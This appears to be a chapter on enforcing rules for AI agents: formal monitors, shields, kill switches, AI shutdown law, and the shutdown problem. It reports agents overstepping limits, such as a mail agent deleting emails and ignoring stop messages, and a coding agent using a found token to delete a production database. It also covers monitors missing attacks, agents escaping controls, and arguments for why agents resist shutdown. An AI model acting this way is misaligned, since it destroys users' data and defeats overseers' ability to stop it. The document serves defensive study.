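"Safety" here is a technical term and doesn't mean the absence of harm. Leaving a hospital database offline may do more harm than reading a forbidden file, but only the second breaks a safety property. Many practical rules combine both kinds of property, such as "bring the database back, and delete nothing while it is down".

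### What a monitor that only halts can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that observe a program's steps and end the program if the next step would break a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

Suppose a run breaks a rule, but a later action could repair the violation. The monitor can't determine whether that action will come. If it lets the run continue and the program stops before making the repair, the violation stands. If it halts the run, it may cut off a run that would have ended acceptably. Exact enforcement by halting is therefore possible only if no violation of the rule can be repaired, which is the definition of a safety property.

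Within that limit, a halting monitor can enforce many rules if it keeps a record of earlier actions. One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. Suppose a coding agent reads a configuration file that contains a password, runs some tests and then posts a bug report on a public website. Reading the file and posting the report are both normal parts of the job, so a gate that checks each call separately would allow both.

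Schneider's monitor for this rule has two states. It starts in one that allows every action. When the program reads the file, the monitor moves permanently to the other state, in which it halts the program at any attempt to send. The monitor can stop this harmful sequence of individually harmless steps by storing only whether the program has read the file.

A counter does the same for backups. If three copies of the records exist, the agent can delete two without harm, but the monitor must block it from deleting the last.

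Several monitors can run side by side and together enforce all of their rules, so a developer could write one monitor for secrets and another for backups without merging them.

The rule about secrets has weaknesses in practice, however. The monitor must recognise every way of sending data, and Schneider warns that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent could put the password in the address of a web request or in a code change to a public repository. The monitor must also keep track of the data as it moves. If the agent copies the password into a shared file and a second agent with its own monitor posts that file, both monitors may miss the violation.

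The rule also blocks harmless messages, such as a bug report that doesn't mention the password. The developer wants no message to reveal the secret, but Schneider shows that this requirement isn't a property. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only the run that takes place. So the developer has to settle for a stricter rule and accept the false blocks.

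### When halting leaves the harm in place

Suppose an agent has to take a database offline, change the structure of a table and bring the database back online. While the database is offline, the run temporarily breaks the rule that the database must come back.

When an agent needs to take a database offline for maintenance, a monitor that can only halt the agent has no good response. Blocking the action prevents the maintenance. Allowing it risks leaving the database down if the agent crashes, reaches its step limit or runs into another gate that ends the run. Halting the agent while the database is down makes things worse, because the agent was about to restore it.

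Schneider gives a commercial example of the same problem. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service. But it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can still stop altogether.

Adding a deadline doesn't fully solve this. A monitor can enforce "Bring the database back within ten steps" by halting, but only in a formal sense. If the monitor ends the run at the tenth step, the agent never takes an eleventh and so never breaks the rule, but the database remains offline. If the deadline is ten minutes instead, halting can't enforce the rule even formally, because the clock keeps running after the agent stops. Schneider makes this distinction between steps and seconds for a rule about how long a program may wait for a resource. Before relying on a monitor, a developer should therefore check what its rule implies about a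 run that stops halfway.

### Monitors that edit the sequence

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analyses monitors that can change a program's actions as well as halt it. It models each monitor as an automaton, an abstract machine that changes state as it receives actions, and defines four types.

| Monitor | What it can do | Example of a rule it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | Pass an action on or end the run | A program may not open a forbidden file |
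| Suppression automaton | Also drop a single action and let the run continue | Users must log in with authentication. The monitor drops an unauthenticated login and passes on the authenticated one that follows |
| Insertion automaton | Pass actions on, end the run or add actions, but not drop single ones | Cable car passengers must show a ticket. The monitor adds this step when someone boards without having done it |
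| Edit automaton | Both drop and add actions | Whoever takes apples must pay. The monitor holds back the taking until the payment arrives |

Software that ends an agent's run at the first blocked action is a truncation automaton. A gate that refuses one call and lets the agent continue is close to a suppression automaton, except that it also reports the refusal to the agent.

Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if the actions it lets out always obey the rule, which in the terms used for gates means it has no misses. It is transparent if it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule, which means it has no false blocks. A monitor that never lets anything out is sound for any rule that an empty run satisfies, but it is useless because it isn't transparent.

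Edit automata are powerful mainly because they can hold actions back. The monitor collects the program's actions without carrying them out, then releases them once the sequence obeys the rule. In the database example, it would hold the commands to take the database offline, change the table and bring the database back online, then release all three together. If the agent crashed after the second command, the database would never have gone down.

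With this technique, an edit automaton can enforce any property that software can check, provided that every run eventually ends. Databases use the same idea in transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. Cordon applies it to AI agents, using a shadow copy and an outbox.

Some agents are meant to run indefinitely. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extends the analysis to runs that never end. It introduces infinite renewal properties, under which an endless run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are acceptable. The run must therefore keep returning to a point where it would be acceptable to stop. Edit automata can enforce every such property, as long as software can check the property and doing nothing is acceptable.

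A single database that repeatedly goes down and comes back fits this definition, because the monitor can release the held actions each time the database returns. With two databases, the method can fail. Suppose an agent takes A offline, then B, brings A back, takes A offline again, brings B back, takes B offline again, and so on. Each database always comes back, so the run obeys the rule. But after the first action, at least one database is always down, so the monitor can never release the held actions.

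### When the agent needs each result

Holding back an AI agent's actions is a serious problem because the agent usually chooses each action after reading the result of the previous one. If the monitor holds back a command, it has no real result to return and would have to make one up.

A monitor cannot always pretend to carry out an action before deciding whether to allow it. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for a reply, check what the program does with the reply and then decide not to send the email. A shadow copy avoids this problem for local files, because the agent can change the copy and get real results. It doesn't help with messages to people or with services outside the developer's control.

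The 2003 paper calls this stricter case "precise enforcement". If a run obeys the rule, the monitor must pass on each action unchanged before it considers the next one. Ligatti and colleagues say that this is usually the right standard for interactive programs that need an action to return a value before they continue. They proved that under this standard, if the program can attempt any actions in any order, all four types of monitor enforce exactly the safety properties, so a monitor that can drop and add actions can't enforce any more rules than one that can only halt the program.

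The database example shows why. When the agent asks to take the database offline, it may be about to stop, in which case the monitor has to change the sequence so that it obeys the rule. But the agent may be about to finish the job properly, in which case the monitor must pass the command on unchanged. The monitor has to act before it is clear which will happen.

This result concerns which rules a monitor can enforce, not how much useful work the agent completes. Dropping one bad action and letting the agent continue may still be much better than ending the run, as it was in several of Mou and colleagues' experiments.

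A developer can get around the limit by restricting what the agent can attempt. Ligatti and colleagues consider programs that another tool has already modified to close every open resource before they exit. A halting monitor can safely let such a program open a resource, since the program is sure to close it. Similarly, a developer could replace the agent's separate commands for taking the database offline and bringing it back with a single tool. This tool would take the database offline, run a maintenance script and bring the database back even if the script fails. The agent could then crash at any time without leaving the database offline, because restoring it would no longer depend on the agent.

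### Why self-critique is not an edit automaton

Output revision replaces one action with another, as an edit automaton does, but it can enforce the same rules only if trusted code outside the model does the editing. The proofs assume that the monitor can correctly determine whether a sequence of actions obeys the rule, and that the program it monitors cannot interfere with it.

The theorems about edit automata provide no guarantee for a model that revises its own draft, because it meets neither condition. The model may misjudge the draft, and planted text can mislead it during revision as well as drafting. Self-critique is also not transparent, since models sometimes turn good answers into bad ones.

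Guarantees can cover simple edits made by fixed code. For instance, a program could replace every permanent deletion with a move to a recoverable folder. A model can also propose the edit if a fixed gate checks the result. The gate then guarantees that the action obeys the rule, while the model helps find an action that is still useful.

### Actions that a monitor can see but not prevent

Schneider's result leaves a gap, because halting cannot enforce some safety properties. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) closed it in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by dividing actions into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. The passage of time is the standard example of the latter.

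A monitor that can only halt a system can enforce a rule that forbids logins for three units of time after a failure. It cannot prevent the failure or the passage of time, but it can prevent the login. It cannot enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three units of time after each request, because the violation occurs when time runs out, which the monitor cannot prevent.

A halting monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation can be traced to an action the monitor can prevent. Basin and colleagues proved that this condition is also sufficient if software can check the rule and an empty run satisfies it. For rules that a machine with a fixed number of states can express, a program can determine in advance whether they are enforceable, though this may take a great deal of computation. For some richer types of rule, no program can determine this in every case.

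The condition helps with harm that an agent sets up but something else completes. If the agent moves "archive_old" to where the nightly job will delete it, the agent's monitor cannot prevent the deletion, because the job runs outside the agent's loop. The move is the last action the monitor can prevent. The developer therefore needs a stricter rule, such as "never move the only backup into a folder that a job empties", and someone has to know about the job to write it.

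### Migrations that stop halfway

Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database in ten equal batches, copying each batch and then deleting it from the old database. If a monitor ends the run after six batches, 6,000 records are in the new database and 4,000 are in the old one. No data has been lost, but an application that reads only one of the databases will be missing customers. The company would have been better off if the migration had finished or never started.

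If both sets of records are in the same database system, the agent can run the whole migration as a transaction, so an interruption leaves the original data unchanged.

Otherwise, reordering the steps can make the migration safe to interrupt. The agent could copy all the records, check the copy, switch the application to the new database and delete the old records last. The application then uses the complete old database until the switch and the complete new one afterwards. As long as the system also copies any changes that customers make during the migration, halting the agent at any point can no longer break the rule "the application must always have a complete set of records".

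Sometimes neither approach is possible, for example because each batch takes effect immediately in another company's system. The remaining option is to use compensating actions, which reverse or make up for earlier ones. Basin and colleagues describe a rule of this type. Each action c has a matching undo action c⁻¹, and after a failure the system must undo its earlier actions, starting with the latest, before it does anything else:

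c₁, c₂, fail, c₂⁻¹, c₁⁻¹

A halting monitor could enforce this rule if it could prevent every action, including failures. In practice it can't prevent failures, and a second one may occur during the undoing:

c₁, c₂, fail, c₂⁻¹, fail

The second failure breaks the rule because the system still had to undo c₁, and the monitor could do nothing about it.

Even without a second failure, the rule doesn't guarantee that the undoing will finish. It only forbids other actions in the meantime, so a system that stops halfway still complies. A halting monitor cannot force a system to take another step, so the developer needs a recovery program outside the agent's loop, with a permanent record of which batches the agent has moved. After a crash, the program can use this record to finish or reverse the migration.

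### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request confirmation that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a surge of requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting in traffic. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped before the junction and others in the middle of it, so drivers had to swerve around them.

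The city's most detailed account is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state regulator. Citing Waymo's figures, it reports that 829 Waymo cars were operating in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. and that they stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of these cases the car eventually drove on. Someone had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, of which there were as many as 64. This is consistent with the count of at least 63 that the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, gave after a hearing in March 2026.

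Some of these stops interfered with emergency services. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move another so that more crews could get through. A third blocked a fire crew on its way to a different fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold.

SFMTA warns that it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut, and that city staff probably recorded only some of the incidents. Neither the filing nor Waymo's account includes an estimate of how many collisions the cars avoided by waiting, so neither shows whether waiting did more harm than good.

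Standing still is not always a safe default. "Never enter a dark junction without confirmation" is a safety property, and a car can satisfy it by stopping. "Never block an ambulance for more than a minute" also forbids a specific bad event, but a car already stopped in the ambulance's path breaks this rule by staying there. The confirmation request works like a gate that fails closed. Blocking a file deletion this way leaves the file where it is, but a stopped car still takes up the road.

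One stopped car is usually only a nuisance, but the power cut affected hundreds at once, and they depended on the same support. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. Clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. Developers who run many agents could face a similar problem if one fault sends all of them to the same few people for approval.

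### Controlled stops

Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most incident reports between 6 and 8 p.m. Suspending the service did not immediately clear the cars already on the road. Waymo says it directed them to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves.

This is a controlled stop, in which a system keeps acting until it reaches a state where stopping does little harm. It takes longer than an abrupt stop, and the system must be able to carry out the final steps. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A car with no power cannot pull over by itself. Flooding caused similar trouble that November, when several cars caused traffic jams because they could not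 navigate the flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

For the agent maintaining a database, a controlled stop could mean refusing new tasks, finishing or undoing the current change, and bringing the database back online before ending the run. Fixed code should carry out these steps because the agent may be malfunctioning. If the agent is deleting files, however, an abrupt stop is better because each further action destroys more data. A monitor therefore needs information about what the agent is doing in order to choose the right type of stop.

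### Shields

Some systems can neither stop nor wait. A traffic light controller, for example, has to show some combination of lights at every moment. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues developed a safeguard called a shield for such systems. It checks each output and immediately replaces any that would break a rule.

Their example is a junction between a highway and a farm road, with three rules:

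- The two roads may never have a green light at the same time.
- Both lights must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- The green light may not pass from one road to the other unless both lights are red in between.

A shield for the first two rules needs no memory:

| Emergency vehicle approaching? | Controller's output | Shield's output |
|---|---|---|
| No | Both red, or one green | No change |
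| No | Both green | Highway green, farm road red |
| Yes | Any | Both red |

The third rule requires the shield to keep track of earlier lights. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller then outputs green for both roads. The shield could leave only the farm road green or turn both lights red, but it cannot determine which of these a correct controller would have output. It therefore tracks both possibilities and uses the controller's next outputs to narrow them down.

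A shield should also change the controller's output as little as possible. Showing red on both roads forever would satisfy all three rules, but no traffic would move. Bloem and colleagues therefore let the shield depart from the controller's output for at most *k* consecutive steps after an error. If the controller makes another error during this period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, where it still enforces the rules but no longer has to stay close to the controller's output.

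Software can generate a shield from the rules alone. The method treats the problem as a game in which the shield must have a permitted response to anything the controller and its surroundings do. The resulting guarantee doesn't depend on how the controller works, so engineers can certify a small shield instead of a large, complicated controller.

The method works only if a permitted output exists in every situation. Two red lights always satisfy the three rules for the junction. But a car in the middle of a dark junction may have no permitted option, because driving on could cause a collision and staying put could block an ambulance.

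Most AI agents that work on computers can wait between actions, so they rarely need a shield. A shield could be useful if an agent controlled a server room's cooling and proposed slowing the fans while the servers were overheating. A gate could refuse the command, but the fans would stay at their current speed, which might already be too slow. A shield would replace the command with a higher speed that engineers had tested in advance.

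## Kill switches for a run already under way

A gate can refuse a command only before the software executes it. If the gate approves a cleanup script that then starts deleting the wrong files, someone needs a kill switch to stop the script while it runs. How much damage the switch prevents depends on what it stops and how quickly.

### Four kinds of switch

People use "kill switch" to mean at least four different things. Suppose an agent runs on a company's server, uses a model that an AI company provides over the internet, and has started a long script that deletes files.

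| What the operator does | What stops | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the agent a message telling it to stop | Nothing, until the model reads the message and complies | Everything |
| Ends the agent's process, the running program that contains its loop | The loop, so the agent proposes nothing new | The script, if it runs as a separate process, and any request that another company's server has already accepted |
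| Withdraws the agent's credentials, such as passwords and access tokens | New requests to services that check those credentials | The agent, the script and anything else that doesn't need those credentials |
| Shuts down the model service | New output from the model, for every customer | The script, and any agent that can switch to another model |

A stop message is the weakest of these kill switches because it only adds text to the model's context. If the software holds new messages until the agent has finished its current request, the stop message arrives too late. Even if it arrives in time, the model may not comply.

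Ending the agent's process works regardless of what the model would have done next. But a program that the agent started can often keep running after the agent stops, so the switch has to end that program too. The agent may also be running in several places. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not stop them.

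Withdrawing credentials is useful when the operator can't find or reach the agent's process. The software company MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which works this way. According to Axios, an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. However, operators can only withdraw credentials they know the agent has.

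Shutting down the model service would not stop the deletion script, which no longer needs the model, and it would interrupt every other customer's work. A shutdown makes more sense when the model is behaving dangerously in many places at once.

TechTarget describes a "hard stop" that cuts an agent's network connections, ends its processes and revokes its credentials together. It also describes a milder quarantine that suspends one session so the agent can resume once someone has fixed the problem.

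### A mail agent that ignored stop messages

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment research at Meta, described how she had connected OpenClaw, an agent that can manage email and calendars, to her inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her emails without asking. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted in Ahmed's (2026) *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. She had to run to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a screenshot in which she tells the agent that it stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

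Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and she thinks its size triggered context compaction, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Compaction condenses a long context to make room for more text, and the instruction to ask first apparently got lost in the process. This would explain why the agent didn't ask for confirmation, but not why it carried on after she told it to stop.

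The evidence consists of Yue's own posts and screenshots. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "reportedly tried to delete" her emails, and news reports disagree about how many it deleted. But there is little doubt that ending the processes stopped the run after her messages had no effect.

### How much harm happens before the stop

Harm continues while people respond to it. If it accumulates at a steady rate, then:

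damage before the stop = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect)

The damage can't exceed the total that the agent could destroy. The time a kill switch takes to work runs from the decision to stop the agent until its last harmful action, including delays such as Yue's run to her computer.

There may be little time to stop a run. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* (September 2026) describes a Reddit post in which a developer said the coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post, since deleted, is the only first-hand account.

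InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer had told the agent to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last one involved rebuilding a test environment that contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that only point to another location, in this case the developer's working files. As SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, so the deletion continued into the working files. The agent had written the faulty cleanup script itself, according to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*.

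The script deleted 48,000 live files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. The table shows how many files it would have deleted at that rate for different response times.

| Total response time | Live files lost | Share of the 48,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 466 | 1% |
| 10 seconds | 4,660 | 10% |
| 30 seconds | 13,980 | 29% |
| 60 seconds | 27,960 | 58% |
| 103 seconds or more | 48,000 | 100% |

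Ten seconds would be very fast for a person. If someone had noticed the problem after 30 seconds, taken 15 to work out what was happening and another 15 to end the right process, they would have lost more than half the files. In fact, nobody noticed in time, and the agent reported the mistake only after the script had finished.

The steady rate is a simplification. InternetUA reports that the script deleted about 55,550 files, including some 7,300 that it was supposed to delete. If it had deleted those first, it would have reached the first live file after about 14 seconds, and stopping it after ten seconds would have saved all the live files.

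Counting files can also understate the harm. The script damaged the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the files. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the contents needed to restore them were gone. Even a quick stop might have come too late to prevent this damage.

### A single request at PocketOS

The deletion at PocketOS in April 2026 was even faster. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, gives his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and its hosting provider, Railway, gives another in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

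According to Crane, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system used for testing. It hit a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the deletion request to Railway. The volume held the production database that PocketOS's customers were using. Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine, that nobody had told it to delete a database, and that Railway's system treated the request like any other with a valid token.

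The two accounts differ on why the token had full access. Crane, who had created it to manage web domains, writes that every Railway token had such access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

They also differ on the backups. Crane wrote that the deletion had wiped them too, and that the newest remaining copy was three months old. Abdelwahab said that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster copies elsewhere. Railway did recover the data, which Crane announced on 27 April in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware. By then his customers had spent a Saturday serving people whose bookings they could not see. The data was difficult but possible to recover, though nobody at PocketOS knew that at the time.

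Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds but doesn't explain what that time covers, and Railway's account gives no duration. The duration matters less than it seems, because both accounts describe a single request. The script on the Windows machine destroyed files one after another, so stopping it halfway would have saved half of them. At PocketOS, no harm occurred until Railway's server accepted the request, and then the whole database was gone. Ending the agent's process a second later would not have stopped the deletion, because it was running on Railway's computers.

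Revoking the agent's own credentials beforehand might not have helped either. The agent used a token that nobody had meant to give it, so an operator probably would not have thought to revoke it.

Railway responded by adding a delay to deletions made through its programming interface, which had taken effect at once. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that users could undo these deletions for 48 hours, as they already could with deletions made in the dashboard. This protects users better than any faster switch could, because people now have two days to notice, decide and act. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, which was far too late in April but would fall well within the 48-hour period.

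### When "cancelled" doesn't mean stopped

It is easy to underestimate how long a stop takes to work, because software can report that a run has stopped while its actions continue. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, July 2026) tested the controls in six widely used open-source agent frameworks, including LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. A framework is ready-made software on which developers build an agent's loop.

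Khan first ran small scripted workflows without any model, so that the results depended only on the framework. Each workflow included an action that wrote a log entry. Khan compared the time of that entry with the time of the pause or stop to tell whether the control had worked.

| Control | What an operator would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for approval | No sensitive action runs until a person decides | In all five frameworks that can pause before an action, another action in the same step ran during the pause |
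| Resume after approval | Finished actions don't run again | Two of the five frameworks tested repeated an action |
| Cancel | Nothing more happens | In all six, at least one kind of tool completed its action after the software had reported the cancellation |
| Time limit | Nothing happens after the deadline | In three of the six, an action took effect after the software had reported the timeout |

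CrewAI is the framework that can't pause before an action, since it asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run. Also unlike the others, it reported a timeout only after the overdue action had finished, so the report was accurate but came too late to protect the operator.

Two features of these frameworks explain most of the faults. First, they run several actions at once to save time, so a pause may hold back only one of them. In a test on 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause, while all 694 actions scheduled after it waited.

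Second, some tools can't be interrupted once they have started. When an operator cancels the run, the framework stops waiting for the tool, but the tool carries on. The same tool can stop cleanly or keep going, depending on how the developer wrote it and in which programming language. The OpenAI Agents SDK sensibly prevents developers from attaching its built-in time limit to a type of tool that it cannot interrupt.

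Khan then tested LangGraph with four live models on three tasks, chosen because they often led models to propose several actions together. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect while the run was waiting for a person to decide. The number ranged from none of 300 runs with a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o. The pause failed to hold the action back in every run where a model proposed the risky combination of actions. The action was complete before the person could respond, however quickly they reacted.

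These runs are weak evidence of how often this happens in everyday use. On simulated retail and airline tasks from another benchmark, models mostly made changes one at a time, so there was usually no second action that the pause could fail to stop. But GPT-4o proposed both actions together in all 500 runs of tasks that called for two separate changes, such as deploying software and notifying colleagues. An attacker can also use prompt injection to make a model propose two actions together. Khan found 13 public reports of related faults, but none described an action that ran while someone was deciding whether to approve it.

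Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every action has to pass through. It holds actions during a pause and refuses them after a rejection or cancellation. When the same 1,200 runs went through SoundGate, no action went through during a pause. In a separate test on the simulated retail tasks, it refused no legitimate change and took about a millisecond per change. SoundGate works only if the developer routes every action through it, because it can't stop a tool that reaches the outside world directly.

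Tools can also be designed to respond to a stop signal. Khan ran a similar test on Temporal, a system for managing long-running programs. A task that checked in regularly received the cancellation and stopped before its action took effect, while an otherwise identical task that never checked in ran to completion. By the same logic, a cleanup script that checked for a stop signal before each deletion would delete at most one more file after the signal arrived.

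Developers need to test a kill switch by checking what happens to the files, the database or the outgoing messages, not only the status on the screen. TechTarget recommends regular shutdown drills that measure response time and confirm that the agent's credentials no longer work.

### Automatic triggers

At 466 files a second, only software can respond in time. TechTarget uses the term "circuit breaker" for a trigger that tracks a quantity, such as spending or the number of requests, and halts the agent when it passes a limit. If the trigger allows *N* harmful actions before it fires, then:

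damage = *N* + rate of harm × time to take effect

A limit of 100 deletions that took half a second to stop the script would have kept the loss to at most about 333 live files. But a correct cleanup involved deleting about 7,300 files, so this limit would have interrupted that too, and the developer would probably have raised it. A limit of 8,000 would have let a correct cleanup finish, but it could also have let the script delete 8,000 live files.

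A trigger tied to the danger would work better than one based on a count. The agent had no reason to delete anything outside the test environment, so the trigger could fire at the first such deletion. It would have to resolve each file's real location, because the paths began inside the test environment and led out of it through the junctions. Leong's sandbox tests involved the same trick with paths.

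Many dangers are harder to define, and companies use models to look for them. Anthropic ran its automated monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios, the monitor never caught 20 of them and caught only 8 every time. Running it again would help with the remaining 12 but not with the 20 it always missed. The research group METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

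A trigger that misses the danger doesn't fire at all, however fast it is. If it misses a share *m* of dangerous runs and responds in time *t* to the rest, the average damage is:

(1 − *m*) × rate of harm × *t* + *m* × total possible damage

If a trigger misses half of all runs like the one that deleted 48,000 files, the average loss with a ten-second response is 26,330 files. Cutting the response to one second only lowers the average to about 24,230, because the missed runs cause nearly all of the damage. Keeping the ten-second response but missing only 10% of the runs would lower it to about 9,000. When detection is this poor, improving it prevents much more damage than speeding up the switch.

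Developers can also detect danger before it causes harm. OpenAI changed its procedures after AI agents escaped their intended controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reports that an AI monitor now reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

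Half an hour is short compared with a day's warning, but the script on the Windows machine finished in under two minutes. A rule that relies on people to respond suits attacks that take time to prepare. A company needs an automatic stop or a delay like Railway's to guard against sudden destruction. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

An automatic switch can fail, for example when it sends its command over a network and the connection drops, leaving the agent running. TechTarget suggests having the agent's software lock itself or switch to a limited mode when it loses contact with the control system. The switch then fails closed, but a connection fault could stop an agent halfway through a change.

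### Shutdown rules in law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. The people who oversee such a system must, as far as is appropriate, be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A button that merely ends the process could fall short if it left the system in a dangerous condition. The Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for many of them and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

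A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu argues that no U.S. law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Lieu's bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require the largest companies to be able to do so. It was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917 and has not become law.

A draft from 13 July covers AI systems that took more than $100 million in computing power to train or otherwise develop. It applies only if the company also earns at least $500 million a year from the system and offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off particular users or all users, and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

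After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these powers. The company could appeal, but would have to obey in the meantime or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. Under the draft, serious incidents include loss of control over a system, interference with a shutdown, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

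Because a complete shutdown can do harm, the bill would also require the Secretary, when writing the detailed rules, to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

These powers mostly concern the model service. They could help against a model that causes harm for days across many customers, but a government order could not arrive in time to save one company's database. Saving the database depends on the switches and delays that the company and its suppliers have installed.

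### Models that anyone can download

Shutting down the model service is possible only if one company runs the model. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer can take down the download page, but people can still run the copies they already have without its permission, and it usually can't end a process on someone else's computer.

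The draft AI Kill Switch Act doesn't clearly cover companies that only publish weights, since they might not count as offering a hosted service or "other similar mechanism". The draft requires the Secretary to consider how companies make their weights available when updating the definitions, so later rules could cover these companies. Even then, developers couldn't control copies they have no means of reaching.

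Whoever runs a copy of the model can still use the other switches. A company whose agent uses a downloaded model can end the agent's process, and its suppliers can refuse the agent's credentials. This works only if the operator wants to stop the agent and can find it. If the operator is a criminal, the victims can only block access to their own systems.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence, so that withdrawing the licence would cut off the computing power. According to Axios, versions of this technology exist but would need to be harder to bypass. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all of the most advanced ones.

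## Whether an agent has reason to accept being stopped

A stop message works only if the agent complies, and the agent that was deleting Summer Yue's emails did not. Years before anyone built agents from language models, researchers began asking why an agent might resist being stopped and how to design one that wouldn't. Recent experiments measure how often current models stop on request.

### Why a goal can be a reason to resist

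Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from 2008, gives the example of a robot that is built to play chess. It plays no chess while it is switched off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. In general form, the argument runs:

1. The agent chooses whichever actions it expects to serve its goal best.
2. A stop would make the agent less likely to achieve its goal.
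3. The agent can make a stop less likely, and can work out how.
4. Nothing else the agent values outweighs what it would lose by stopping.
5. The agent will therefore try to avoid a stop.

The argument doesn't require a survival instinct. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, conclude that almost any goal gives an agent this incentive.

Premise 2 usually holds while work is unfinished, but it fails once the work is done or if someone else would complete it just as well. Premise 3 depends on the agent's abilities and access. Soares and colleagues note that simple programs are easy to switch off, and that the problem arises only when an agent is capable enough to consider interfering.

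Thorstad (2026) questions premise 4 in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent may have several goals, including respecting people's wishes. Continuing to run could serve one goal and conflict with another, so the argument needs further assumptions about what the agent values and how strongly.

Premise 1 is the hardest to apply to language models. Omohundro defends it by pointing out that inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. Omohundro expects a system that can improve itself to remove such inconsistencies until it maximises a utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score.

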